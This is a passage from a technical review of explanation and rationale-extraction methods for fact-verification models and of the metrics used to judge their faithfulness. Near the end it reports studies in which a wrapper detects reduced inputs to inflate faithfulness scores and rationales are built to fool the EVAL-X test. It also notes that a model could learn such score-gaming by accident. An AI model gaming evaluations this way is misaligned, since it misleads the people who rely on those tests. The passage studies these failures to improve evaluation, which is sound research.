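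Exact match is the share of claims for which the method selected every marked piece and nothing else. Without marks, the edge mask's exact match was more than double the information bottleneck's. The edge mask had a recall of 88.30% and a precision of 79.15%, so it was more likely to add unmarked pieces than to miss marked ones.

The comparison is uneven, though. The pipeline bases its verdict on one piece of evidence, and Glockner's model could select only two, although the average claim has more than four marked pieces. The information bottleneck kept about a fifth of the evidence for every claim, which probably limited its exact matches.

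Verdict accuracy is an especially poor basis for comparing the extraction methods. SaGP's frozen verifier was already 85.6% accurate before any extraction, and the fidelity loss trains SaGP to reproduce the verifier's verdicts, so its 85.15% accuracy shows that it does this well. A BERT baseline in the same comparison reached only 65.20%, but much of SaGP's lead may come from starting with a better verifier.

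The rationale F1 is harder to explain, because SaGP's losses don't use the annotators' rationale labels. The verifier may rely on much the same evidence as people. But table cells make up two-thirds of the pieces annotators marked, so a selector that tended to pick cells would also score well if most distractors were sentences. Si and colleagues don't report how many distractors were cells, or how well a simple rule such as "select every cell" would score.

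Without human marks, the node mask did worse than the edge mask. Si and colleagues suspect that the node mask removes information needed for the reasoning, since it weakens a piece's message to every node at once. Adding marks raised the node mask's F1 by 14 points but hardly changed the edge mask's. They think this is because the marks show which pieces matter but not which edges do.

Verdict accuracy barely changed with either mask, though it fell slightly with the node mask. With marks, the two masks together agreed best with annotators, but the edge mask alone stayed closest to the original verifier's accuracy. Choosing a version by its F1 would therefore favour plausibility (agreement with annotators) over closeness to the original verifier.

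### Errors in the extracted rationales

Si and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen rationales for errors. Some distractors shared so many words with the claim that SaGP wrongly selected them as evidence. SaGP also missed implicit connections between entities, especially in tables.

One example is a claim about Victoria Falls and the Zambezi River. SaGP selected three sentences from the page on the falls, with scores of about 0.9 each. These sentences mention only "the river", and SaGP missed the table cells that connect the falls to the Zambezi.

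This is an error when judged against the human marks, but it may still accurately describe what the verifier did. The verifier could have identified the river as the Zambezi because the claim names it. Deleting the table cells and rerunning the frozen verifier would help test this. If its confidence stayed the same, the verifier probably didn't need the cells, and SaGP would have been right to leave them out.

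### Why two of the losses change little

Removing the topology loss from the edge-mask version lowered F1 from 80.08 to 80.01, while removing the compactness loss raised it to 80.25. The shape of the graph explains why neither loss helps much.

The compactness loss comes from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, who wanted to find meaningful parts of graphs such as molecules. Most atoms in a molecule are bonded to only a few others, so some groups of atoms have many internal edges and few external ones. The loss favours such groups and reaches zero when no edges connect the selected nodes to the rest.

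In a complete graph, every group of the same size has the same number of internal and external edges. Suppose each node also has an edge to itself and the normalisation works row by row, as in the original loss. If *q* is the average of the probabilities *sᵢ*, the loss simplifies to

√( 2*q*² + 2(1 − *q*)² )

Selecting any five of 20 pieces gives *q* = 0.25 and a loss of 1.12, whether they are the five marked pieces or five distractors. Assigning all 20 pieces a probability of 0.25 gives the same loss, so the loss doesn't separate the rationale from the rest. The loss reaches its minimum of 1.00 at *q* = 0.5, so it favours selecting ten of the 20 pieces, more than twice the size of the average human-marked rationale.

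The topology loss has a similar problem. Its target is the original table of edges, and in a complete graph every pair of pieces has an edge. The loss therefore rewards similar representations for every pair, even a useful sentence and a distractor, and contains no information about which edges matter.

Both losses had a small effect on the edge mask. With them, SaGP kept 3.31% of the edges, compared with 4.80% without them.

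### Can unselected text still reach the verdict?

Si and colleagues state that information masked out of the graph doesn't pass to other nodes. Their formulas don't guarantee this, because a sigmoid never produces exactly zero. Schlichtkrull and colleagues treat any edge with a non-zero value as open for this reason.

A distractor can affect the verdict in two ways. It can send messages to selected nodes, and its own node can contribute to the sum *R* through a small *sᵢ*. To see how these contributions add up in an invented example, suppose there are five rationale pieces and 15 distractors. Every node keeps its own representation in full, edges between rationale pieces have a mask value of 0.9, and all other edges have 0.1. The selector gives each rationale piece a probability of 0.9 and each distractor 0.1.

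After one layer, ignoring *W* and ReLU, each rationale piece contributes 4.29 units to *R* and each distractor contributes 0.69. The 15 distractors together contribute 10.35 of the 31.80 units, or about 33%. Even if the selection probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, the distractors would still contribute 25%, because their messages have already reached the selected nodes. If the mask values and probabilities of 0.1 fell to 0.01, the distractors' share would be about 4%. Their share therefore depends on how close to zero these values get, and Si and colleagues don't report the distribution.

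The edge mask can also separate a node from its text. It has a value for each node's edge to itself, and no loss term keeps that edge open. If the mask closed it, the node's new representation would come entirely from other nodes' messages. SaGP could then include one sentence in the rationale while basing the verdict on another.

The verdict could also come from the wording of the claim, which every node contains because RoBERTa reads it with each piece.

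The full graph's verdict can also influence the subgraph's through the fitting itself. For each claim, SaGP adjusts hundreds of mask scores using a fidelity loss that pushes the subgraph's verdict toward the full graph's. The paper doesn't specify whether the final layer stays frozen. If that layer is also adjusted for each claim, it could learn to repeat the full graph's verdict regardless of what the selected evidence contains.

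### A gap in the description of the node mask

The formula as printed can't produce the node-mask results. Plain graph convolution gives every node in a complete graph with self-loops the same representation. The node mask doesn't prevent this, because it changes the weights equally for every receiving node. The selector would then give every piece the same probability and select all of them or none. Selecting all of them would give a precision of about 21%, while the node mask's was 75.19%.

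The implementation must therefore have included something else. It might have added each node's old representation to its new one, or *A* might already have contained self-loops before the formula added more. In the second case, each node's weight on itself would be 2/21 and its weight on every other node 1/21. The nodes would no longer be identical, but each layer would make the differences between them 21 times smaller, before applying *W* and ReLU. The paper describes neither arrangement and doesn't link to any code.

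### Removing edges without changing the verdict

Apart from agreement with annotators and verdict accuracy, Si and colleagues tested only how many edges SaGP could remove without changing the verdict. They report that the edge mask removed an average of 367.4 out of 420 edges and kept 3.31%, but removing that many would leave 12.5%. The figures do fit a total of 380, the number of edges between 20 nodes without self-loops, which would leave 12.6 edges, or 3.3%.

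Si and colleagues define the fidelity score in this test as the proportion of claims whose verdict stays the same, but they report 1.95 and mark lower scores as better. They borrowed their measures from *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021), a method for finding edges whose removal changes a prediction. A low proportion of unchanged predictions is a success for that method, but SaGP aims to keep predictions unchanged.

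They also describe the 1.95% as a fall in accuracy, but accuracy fell by only 0.45 points. The two numbers are consistent if 1.95% is the proportion of verdicts that changed, with about 1.2% of claims going from right to wrong and 0.75% from wrong to right.

Si and colleagues conclude from this that the verifier relies heavily on a few important edges. The result would also fit a verifier that hardly needs edges at all. If the count of 380 excludes self-loops, each piece of evidence can still contribute its text through its own node after the other edges are removed. Testing the verifier with randomly chosen edges, or with no edges between pieces, would help show which explanation is right. Si and colleagues don't report such a test, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran one on their question-answering network and found that removing a random quarter of the edges GraphMask had kept greatly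 reduced performance.

The number of edges kept also depends partly on the settings. If the size loss is a plain sum, keeping all 380 edges fully open adds 380 × 0.005 = 1.9 to the loss. A subgraph that gave each verdict a probability of 0.5 would have a fidelity loss of only 0.69. The fitting therefore strongly favors closing edges wherever the verdict can be preserved without them.

Twelve edges are enough to connect four pieces to one another in both directions, so the surviving edges might all lie within the rationale. Si and colleagues show the mask for one claim but don't report how often this happens.

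More importantly, they never run the frozen verifier on the rationale alone, or on the evidence without it, so they don't test for the sharp drop in performance that they use to define a rationale. A full evaluation would need several tests, because *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* found that a graph explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

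Another possible check is to extract a rationale again from the subgraph. If the subgraph contains what the network used, the new rationale should match the old one. According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), existing graph networks that explain their own predictions often fail this check, though the mismatches are mostly on unimportant edges.

### Would a strict selection solve the problem?

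Deleting the unselected nodes before message passing would stop their text from reaching the verdict directly. This would create an extract-then-predict model for graphs, with the same weakness as the text versions. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that several such models can reach the best possible accuracy with irrelevant explanations.

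In one example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then give the right answer from the colour of the selected node alone, even though the explanation includes none of the nodes that the extractor counted.

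Azzolin and colleagues found similar behaviour after ordinary training. One model classified the sentiment of sentences, represented as graphs of words, and could keep only 10% of the nodes. It was 82.5% accurate while selecting punctuation and common function words. Another model was 83.0% accurate and consistently selected emotional words. Neither accuracy nor the small size of a rationale would have shown which explanation was meaningful.

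Si and colleagues revised several parts of SaGP's design in their 2023 paper. They trained the selectors across many claims instead of fitting a separate mask to each claim, and applied the sentence mask again when combining the evidence into a verdict. An optional step masks the representations at every layer to keep removed text from re-entering. They did not compare the new method with SaGP, so we can't tell from their results how much these changes helped.

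## Can a method pick the right words from the right sentences?

A rationale made of whole sentences includes words irrelevant to the verdict. For instance, one sentence needed for the Carpentaria claim also gives the size of the wetlands. Selecting individual words avoids this, but word-level methods also pick words from distractors. When Si and colleagues applied one such method, VMASK, to the Carpentaria claim, it selected words from all three needed sentences and both distractors.

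They designed CURE (Consistent mUlti-granular Rationale Extraction) to find the "right tokens" in the "right sentences". They first posted the paper in 2023, after SaGP, and published a revised version in 2024.

### How other methods score words

Four of the methods compared with CURE explain the verifier's output post hoc by scoring each word. One of them, LIME, fits a simple model to the verifier's outputs on altered inputs.

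*SHAP* estimates Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the verifier's confidence, taken over every order in which the words could be added. The same calculation works for the two pieces of evidence in the town-hall example. Suppose the verifier's confidence is 0.50 with no evidence or with B alone, 0.55 with A alone, and 0.93 with both. Adding A first raises confidence by 0.05, and adding it after B raises it by 0.43, so A's value is 0.24. B's contributions are 0 and 0.38, so its value is 0.19. Both pieces get credit, although neither raises confidence much alone.

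*Integrated gradients* gradually changes a blank input into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduces *DiffMask*, which trains a small network to predict, from a model's internal representations, which words the model can do without. The network learns to keep as few words as possible while limiting the change in the model's output. Like GraphMask, DiffMask learns from many examples, which reduces hindsight bias.

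One example analysed with DiffMask suggests that a faithful explanation may need words from a distractor. The question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. One sentence gives the answer, and another describes where the Panthers practised. DiffMask showed that the model used words from both sentences, perhaps to tell the teams apart. A verifier might likewise need a distractor's words to rule that sentence out.

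On FEVER and a similar task, Sun and colleagues found that word-level explanations often agreed with human annotators less than randomly chosen words did. Scores for single words also omit the relations between them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a FEVER claim whose highest-scoring words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". That list doesn't show whether the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence.

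### How CURE works

CURE explains a verifier that combines Transformer-XH's message passing with TARSA's capsule network. Si and colleagues first train and freeze the verifier, then train two small networks that take its internal representations as input. One produces a mask for the words in the evidence, and the other a mask for the sentences.

CURE keeps a word only if the word mask keeps it and the sentence mask keeps its sentence. If the word mask keeps "Gulf" in the sentence about the islands but the sentence mask drops that sentence, CURE drops "Gulf" too. CURE keeps a link between two pieces of evidence only if the sentence mask keeps both. The sentence mask also keeps dropped pieces out when the capsule network combines the evidence.

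Removing a word completely requires a mask value of exactly 0, but training requires values that can change gradually. *Hard Concrete gates* allow both. Each gate draws a random number *s* between 0 and 1 from a distribution that training can shift towards either end. It then stretches the number and cuts off the excess:

*z* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1))

An *s* of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, an *s* of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and an *s* of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. With the settings in the paper's illustration, about a third of the draws are exactly 0 and another third are exactly 1. After training, CURE keeps a word if its average mask value is above a threshold.

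According to the paper's formula, CURE removes a word by multiplying its representation by zero. De Cao and colleagues instead replace the word with a vector learned in training, because a vector of zeros may itself carry information for the model.

Five losses train the two masks:

| Loss | What it measures | Purpose | Weight on HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Distance between the verifier's outputs on the rationale and on the full input | Preserve the output | 1 |
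| Consistency | Mismatch between the sentence mask and the word scores added up for each sentence | Make the masks agree | 0.1 |
| Sentence salience | Mismatch between the sentence mask and the human-marked rationale | Find the needed sentences | 1 |
| Word salience | Mismatch between the word scores and integrated gradients | Guide the choice of words | 0.15 |
| Sparsity | Sum of the word scores | Keep fewer words | 0.2 |

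As printed, the consistency loss uses softmax to convert the word totals and the sentence scores into shares, then compares them. Softmax depends only on the differences between values, and the sentence scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the shares can match only if the word totals of any two sentences differ by 1 or less. A needed sentence with 30 kept words and a distractor with none would count as a mismatch, although that is the result CURE should produce. The implementation may scale the totals differently. Removing this loss lowered the noiselessness score, described below, from 0.52 to 0.26 on LIAR-PLUS but hardly changed it on HoVer.

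### The noiselessness score

Si and colleagues introduced a score for how well a method avoids words from distractors:

noiselessness = 1 − (average share of words kept in distractors) / (average share of words kept in needed pieces)

Suppose each piece of evidence has ten words. A method keeps six words from one needed piece and four from another, an average share of 0.5. It keeps two, one and no words from three distractors, an average share of 0.1. Its noiselessness is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. Keeping every word would give 0, and keeping a larger share of the distractors than of the needed pieces would give a negative score.

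The score is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the length of the rationale. A rationale with no words from the distractors would score a perfect 1 whether it contained one word from a needed piece or every word of every needed piece. For this reason, Si and colleagues advise reading the score alongside verdict accuracy. The score is also computed without the verifier's output, so it measures plausibility when human marks define the needed pieces.

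The paper also reports a version of the score in which CURE's own sentence mask defines the needed pieces. CURE scores 0.95 on HoVer this way, but that only measures how well its two masks agree. The figures in the paper's 2023 version show that CURE still kept 3% of the words in sentences its sentence mask had dropped. Combining the masks would have removed all of those words, so the score apparently uses the word mask alone.

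### Results on three datasets

The comparison includes eight word-level methods and four sentence-level ones. This table gives the word-level results on HoVer, where human annotations define which pieces are needed. DeClarE selects words by attention, and VMASK applies an information bottleneck to words. The first four methods make their own predictions, so they have no output distance from the frozen verifier.

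| Method | Words kept in needed pieces (%) | Words kept in distractors (%) | Noiselessness | Output distance | Verdict accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.07 | – | 50.2 |
| DeClarE | 53.1 | 42.1 | 0.21 | – | 50.8 |
| FRESH | 32.5 | 56.5 | −0.74 | – | 60.3 |
| VMASK | 54.4 | 34.2 | 0.37 | – | 74.4 |
| LIME | 9.8 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 50.0 |
| SHAP | 74.0 | 67.6 | 0.09 | 2.61 | 59.8 |
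| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 36.5 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 50.0 |
| DiffMask | 17.8 | 6.3 | 0.65 | 1.16 | 71.5 |
| CURE | 69.9 | 17.8 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 77.0 |

CURE had the highest noiselessness, the smallest distance and the highest accuracy. Its accuracy was three points below the 80.0% that the frozen verifier achieved on the full input. On one HoVer claim about plants, CURE removed the only distractor and kept useful phrases such as "cypress family Cupressaceae", but it also kept the irrelevant fact that one genus has over 750 species.

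However, the baselines were weak. Ten of the twelve, including all four sentence-level methods, labelled less than 63.7% of HoVer claims correctly, the accuracy Jiang and colleagues reported for a model given no evidence.

The next table shows CURE's results on all three datasets, and what happened when Si and colleagues removed the loss based on human marks.

| | HoVer | LIAR-PLUS | PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
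| Accuracy on full input (%) | 80.0 | 83.1 | 71.6 |
| Accuracy on CURE's rationale (%) | 77.0 | 82.1 | 69.5 |
| Noiselessness, CURE | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Noiselessness, CURE without human marks | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Noiselessness, best baseline | 0.71 (LIME) | 0.48 (LIME) | 0.15 (FRESH) |
| Distance, CURE | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Distance, CURE without human marks | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Distance, best baseline (integrated gradients) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

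When trained without human marks, CURE no longer had the best noiselessness on any dataset, and on HoVer it scored below both LIME and DiffMask. Its lead in noiselessness therefore depends on training with the same kind of marks used to compute the score. The eight word-level baselines don't use sentence marks.

CURE still had the smallest distance when trained without human marks. On PolitiHop, its distance was smaller than when it was trained with them, so training on the marks may have moved the rationale away from what the verifier needed to reproduce its output.

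### Is the output distance a fair comparison?

The distance is also CURE's fidelity loss, so CURE trains directly on the measure used to test it, while LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients don't. DiffMask limits changes in the output, but its large distances suggest that this limit didn't work well in these experiments.

CURE kept about 70% of the words in needed pieces, while LIME kept about 10%. LIME's accuracy and F1 on all three datasets match those of a verifier that gives every claim the same verdict, probably because LIME removed so much text that the verifier could no longer tell claims apart. A fairer test would have each method keep the same number of words and compare the results with a random selection of that size.

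Si and colleagues presumably measured the distances for at least some baselines on a different scale. The capsule network gives each label a value between 0 and 1. If those values are the outputs, the distance can't exceed 1.41 with two labels or 1.73 with three. But SHAP's distance on HoVer is 2.61, and DiffMask's on LIAR-PLUS is 4.22.

Even a fair distance would show only that removing the other words changed the verifier's output little. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) studied the closely related sufficiency score on six datasets and found that it mainly reflects the influence of the removed text and gives only relative information about a rationale. CURE also leaves the claim's words unmasked, so part of the preserved output could come from the claim's wording. Si and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove the rationale and keep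 the rest, which would help test whether the verifier needed the selected words.

### Problems with the HoVer and PolitiHop scores

On HoVer, finding the marked sentences seems to be easy. A baseline called Learning from Rationales found 99.9% of them with a precision of 90.3%, and DeYoung's pipeline and CURE scored almost the same. None of them can be selecting everything, because annotators marked an average of 3.37 of the five pieces, so keeping all five would give a precision of about 67%. Some cue apparently separates most distractors from the marked sentences, but Si and colleagues don't investigate what it is.

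Learning from Rationales had nearly perfect recall of the evidence people marked, but it labelled only 51.1% of the claims correctly, about the same as guessing. This shows that a model can find the evidence without being able to use it.

PolitiHop has a problem with unbalanced labels. Ostrowski and colleagues report that answering "false" every time gives an accuracy of 69.5% and an F1 of 27.3 on the dataset's 141 development claims. CURE's accuracy is also 69.5%, with an F1 of 32.4 in one of the CURE paper's tables and 34.6 in another, which suggests that nearly all its verdicts were "false". LIME, DeClarE and integrated gradients have the same accuracy and F1 as always answering "false".

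Given the full input, the frozen verifier labels 71.6% of claims correctly, only three claims more than it would by always giving the same answer. PolitiHop is therefore a weak test of whether a rationale preserves the reasoning behind a verdict, since a verifier that usually answers "false" could do so with almost any evidence.

LIAR-PLUS has a different problem, because its "marked" sentences come from automatic summaries. For one claim about a Texas politician, the marked sentences include a line inviting readers to click for more about PolitiFact, and CURE selected it. Si and colleagues defend the choice, saying the line helps establish that another sentence is correct. A simpler explanation is that the automatic summary included standard website text and CURE learned to select it.

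### Human marks and ratings for words

To test the choice of words more directly, Si and colleagues had three annotators mark the important words for 150 HoVer claims. They marked about 20% of the words, and their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. CURE's F1 against these marks was 67.5, compared with 54.2 for LIME, 52.5 for VMASK, 51.1 for integrated gradients and 36.4 for SHAP.

The annotators knew the correct verdict and which sentences earlier annotators had marked, and they were instructed to focus on those sentences. CURE was trained on the same kind of sentence marks, so it had an advantage over the other methods.

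Some of CURE's lead probably comes from choosing better words. If all the pieces were the same length, keeping every word of the marked sentences would give an F1 of roughly 52, well below CURE's score. But CURE selects far more words than the annotators do. Under the same assumption, it keeps just over half of all the words, so at most about 38% of its selection could be words the annotators marked. The reported F1 doesn't show this because it averages the scores for kept and removed words.

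In a second study, three people rated rationales from CURE, VMASK and DiffMask for 50 claims on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated three qualities:

- *Correctness:* how well the words lead a reader to the correct verdict.
- *Faithfulness:* how well the words lead a reader to the model's verdict.
- *Noiselessness:* how free the words are of irrelevant material.

CURE scored highest on the first two and on the average. DiffMask scored highest on noiselessness because, according to Si and colleagues, it had removed almost everything.

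The "faithfulness" rating measures a form of simulatability, or whether a reader can reach the model's verdict from the selected words. A reader can do this even if the model didn't use those words, especially when the verdict is correct. In those cases, the first two ratings measure the same thing. The raters also saw only words from the sentence rationale, so the study couldn't test whether CURE had solved the original problem of methods selecting words from distractors.

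### Testing words when the source is known

A stronger test would use cases where experimenters know which text the model used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) builds such cases for question answering. In one example, a false passage places the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara, and an irrelevant passage places a wrestling company's headquarters in Santiago. If the model normally answers "Newport" but answers "Ankara" when given these passages, it must have used the false one. A good explanation should therefore rank the false passage's words above those of the irrelevant passage.

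The researchers tested four methods on five language models. MechLight, which uses the attention heads most important for drawing on the supplied text, did best. Integrated gradients and ordinary attention did poorly in most settings. All four methods became less accurate as the text grew longer, and all were biased towards passages in a particular position. Integrated gradients and a method that removes one word at a time favoured the later passage, while MechLight and ordinary attention favoured the earlier one.

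These results raise doubts about using integrated gradients to guide CURE's choice of words, although removing that guidance barely changed its results on HoVer. The test covers only answers that a single passage states outright. To test multi-hop claims, experimenters would need cases where they know the verifier combined several pieces of evidence, which is much harder to arrange.

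## Can the tests of faithfulness be trusted?

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and most versions of fidelity involve deleting part of the input and running the verifier again. They test faithfulness only if the verifier's output on the reduced input shows how it used the full input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that it often doesn't, because removing words creates text unlike anything in the model's training data.

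Earlier researchers objected that when removing words lowers a model's confidence, nobody can tell whether the cause is the lost information or the strange input. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak. They argue that for any one trained model, removing the words unambiguously changed the prediction. A different model, trained on incomplete text, might have reacted differently.

Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs that training never covered, the output depends heavily on accidents, such as the random starting values of the model's weights. Suppose BERT is trained to classify the sentiment of single words, and an experimenter measures a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's placeholder for missing text. None of the sentiment examples contained the placeholder, so the model's response to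 it, which affects every importance score, can't come from the sentiment data.

Deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text, but the result can still differ from what a fact verifier was trained on. SaGP's verifier, for example, trained only on claims paired with their human-marked rationales, so it never received a claim without its evidence, which is the input that comprehensiveness requires.

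### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five methods of removal:

- deleting the word, as DeYoung and colleagues do
- replacing it with the placeholder
- leaving it in place but blocking the model's attention to it
- replacing its numerical representation with zeros
- having a language model suggest replacements and averaging the predictions over them

They trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. All five methods removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

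Blocking attention and using the placeholder reduced accuracy the least. Deletion was up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocking attention, and using zeros was up to 10.45 points less accurate than using the placeholder. Averaging over replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. The same rationale can therefore score differently depending on how the experimenter removes the other words.

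### Training on incomplete text

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete text as well as full text. The model receives every example twice with the correct label, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, which are chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on full inputs by an average of 0.7 points, but it raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

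It also changed the faithfulness scores. The table gives FEVER results under DeYoung's definitions. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random sets and keeps any small change that improves the score.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with incomplete text | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with incomplete text |
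|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Random search | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Parallel local search | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Comprehensiveness scores fell by about a third or more for three of the four methods. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs had made it easier to find words whose removal pushed the model's confidence to an extreme, and so easier to raise the score.

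The new training may also have taught the verifier to need less evidence. Hase and colleagues never removed words from the claim in testing, and presumably not in training either. Suppose a verdict depends on one word in each of two pieces of evidence. Both words would remain in about 0.25% of the copies that keep 5% of the text, and in 25% of those that keep half. Averaged over the four settings, only about 8% of the copies would contain both words, but every copy would have the correct label. On the other 92%, the verifier could do well only by guessing from the claim or from partial evidence.

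Hsia and colleagues also object that when a test involves retraining, the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. Developers can avoid this problem by deploying the retrained verifier, but an outsider auditing an existing verifier can't.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, try to stay closer to the original model. In their example, painting the sky a single colour might confuse a classifier that tells cows from camels, even if the sky is irrelevant to its decisions. Their method, DiET, copies the classifier and alternates between two steps. It looks for the smallest part of each image that preserves the copy's output, then trains the copy to keep the same output when the rest is removed, while still matching the original classifier.

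Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on images where they knew roughly which parts mattered, and its explanations matched those parts. Their proof that such an approach can find the right parts assumes an ideal classifier and no redundant evidence, so it wouldn't cover the town-hall claim when pieces C and D provide a second way to reach the verdict.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

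Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit the strangeness of reduced inputs on purpose. They put a wrapper around a trained model. The wrapper includes a second BERT model, which learns to recognise whether an input is a full text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed. For the last two, it also learns which verdict the rationale belongs to. The wrapper then acts as follows:

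- It passes a full text to the original model, which gives its usual output.
- For a rationale on its own, it outputs a confidence of 1 in the matching verdict.
- For a text without its rationale, it outputs a confidence of 0 in that verdict.

Suppose the original model's confidence is 0.7 on a full film review and 0.4 without the rationale, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper replaces 0.4 with 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for this review.

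The next table shows the effect when the rationale is the top-ranked 10% of words. The sign of sufficiency is reversed in the table, so higher is better.

| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after | Verdict F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 92.4 → 92.4 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 92.4 → 92.4 |
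| Film reviews, random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | 92.4 → 92.4 |
| FEVER, LIME | 0.09 → 0.91 | −0.23 → −0.06 | 90.7 → 90.0 |
| FEVER, random words | 0.04 → 0.91 | −0.24 → −0.15 | 90.7 → 90.0 |

On film reviews, the wrapper didn't change the verdicts or explanations for full texts. But randomly chosen words scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. On FEVER, the small fall in F1 probably means the detector sometimes misclassified a full input as a reduced one. The paper's FEVER scores for attention and a gradient method are identical to those for another dataset, which looks like a copying error.

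Scores can differ widely between studies even when nobody manipulates them. LIME's comprehensiveness on FEVER is 0.09 in this paper but 0.34 for the ordinary model that Hase and colleagues tested, although both teams used BERT. The teams removed different amounts of text, and apparently in different ways.

Hsia and colleagues argue that such a wrapper matters even if a developer who wanted an honest explanation wouldn't build one, because a benchmark is useful only if trying to score well on it leads to real improvements. A model could also learn a similar trick by accident if its training rewards good scores. The faithfulness objective that Atanasova and colleagues used rewards a model for changing its verdict when the selected sentences are missing, and a model could do this by recognising incomplete documents. Their model probably didn't learn to do this, since it usually kept its verdict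 without those sentences.

### How a code can pass a test for codes

*EVAL-X*, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for rationales that hide the verdict in a code. It trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts with their correct labels, then gives it only the rationale. If the rationale contains a code, the evaluator's accuracy should be much lower than the model's because the evaluator never learned that code. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detecting a code.

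They found two ways to pass the test on film reviews. In the first, they selected the words in the review that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the model had chosen, without using any information about how the model had reached its verdict. With ten words, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the model, so the test did not detect the code. With 100 words, the evaluator's accuracy rose to 92.4%.

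The second way to cheat requires access to the evaluator. A cheater can try one word after another until the evaluator gives the desired verdict, then present that word as the rationale. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without access, by training four imitations of the evaluator and combining their votes. The resulting rationales passed the accuracy test once they contained 50 words.

The evaluator's output was correct, because the typical words did support the label. A word like "superb" is good evidence that a review is positive, whether or not the model used it. EVAL-X therefore tests whether a rationale supports a label, not whether the model relied on that rationale.

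### Human marks depend on the instructions

Comparing rationales with human marks doesn't require reduced inputs, but the marks depend on how researchers collect them. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave crowd-workers different instructions for the same texts. Workers marked 21% of the words in film-review sentences when told to mark each word whose removal would lower their confidence in the label, and 45% when shown examples with long phrases marked.

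The instructions also changed which explanation method looked best. Integrated gradients ranked first of five methods against the first set of marks, with an agreement of 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.34 against the second set and ranked third, behind two other gradient methods at 0.41. Both comparisons used the same model and importance scores, although each method selected more words when the annotators had marked more.

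Worker quality mattered too. Workers with an approval rate above 80% marked no words in about 17% of their annotations for a set of commonsense questions, although the instructions said such work would be rejected. For FEVER, Chiang and Lee found detailed instructions but little information about how the annotators were selected or paid.

These experiments used single words in short texts, but instructions could matter even more for multi-hop evidence. Suppose annotators of the town-hall claim had to mark each piece whose removal would lower their confidence. If C and D formed a second complete argument, removing any one piece would still leave one argument intact, so a careful annotator might mark nothing.

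One response is to accept more than one answer. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues point out that many language tasks have several correct answers, and that annotators often disagree even when there is only one. FEVEROUS and PolitiHop already allow for more than one answer to some extent by recording alternative sets of evidence.

Another response is to review the marks when a model disagrees with them. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a benchmark that does this for verdicts on claims in research reports. Reviewers could do the same for rationales and, in the Sardouk example, accept the sentence about the dates of the Games in place of the one from the Seoul page.

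Comparing rationales with better human annotations would still not test faithfulness, because a faithful rationale for a faulty verifier should disagree with those annotations. An unfaithful explanation can also match the human one. Azzolin and colleagues trained graph networks to give explanations very close to the human-defined ones while also relying on information that the explanations left out.

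### Planted answers in graphs

Researchers who study graph networks often test explanation methods against a planted answer instead of human annotations. They might add five nodes in the shape of a house to a random graph, train a network to detect the house, and then check whether an explanation method selects those five nodes.

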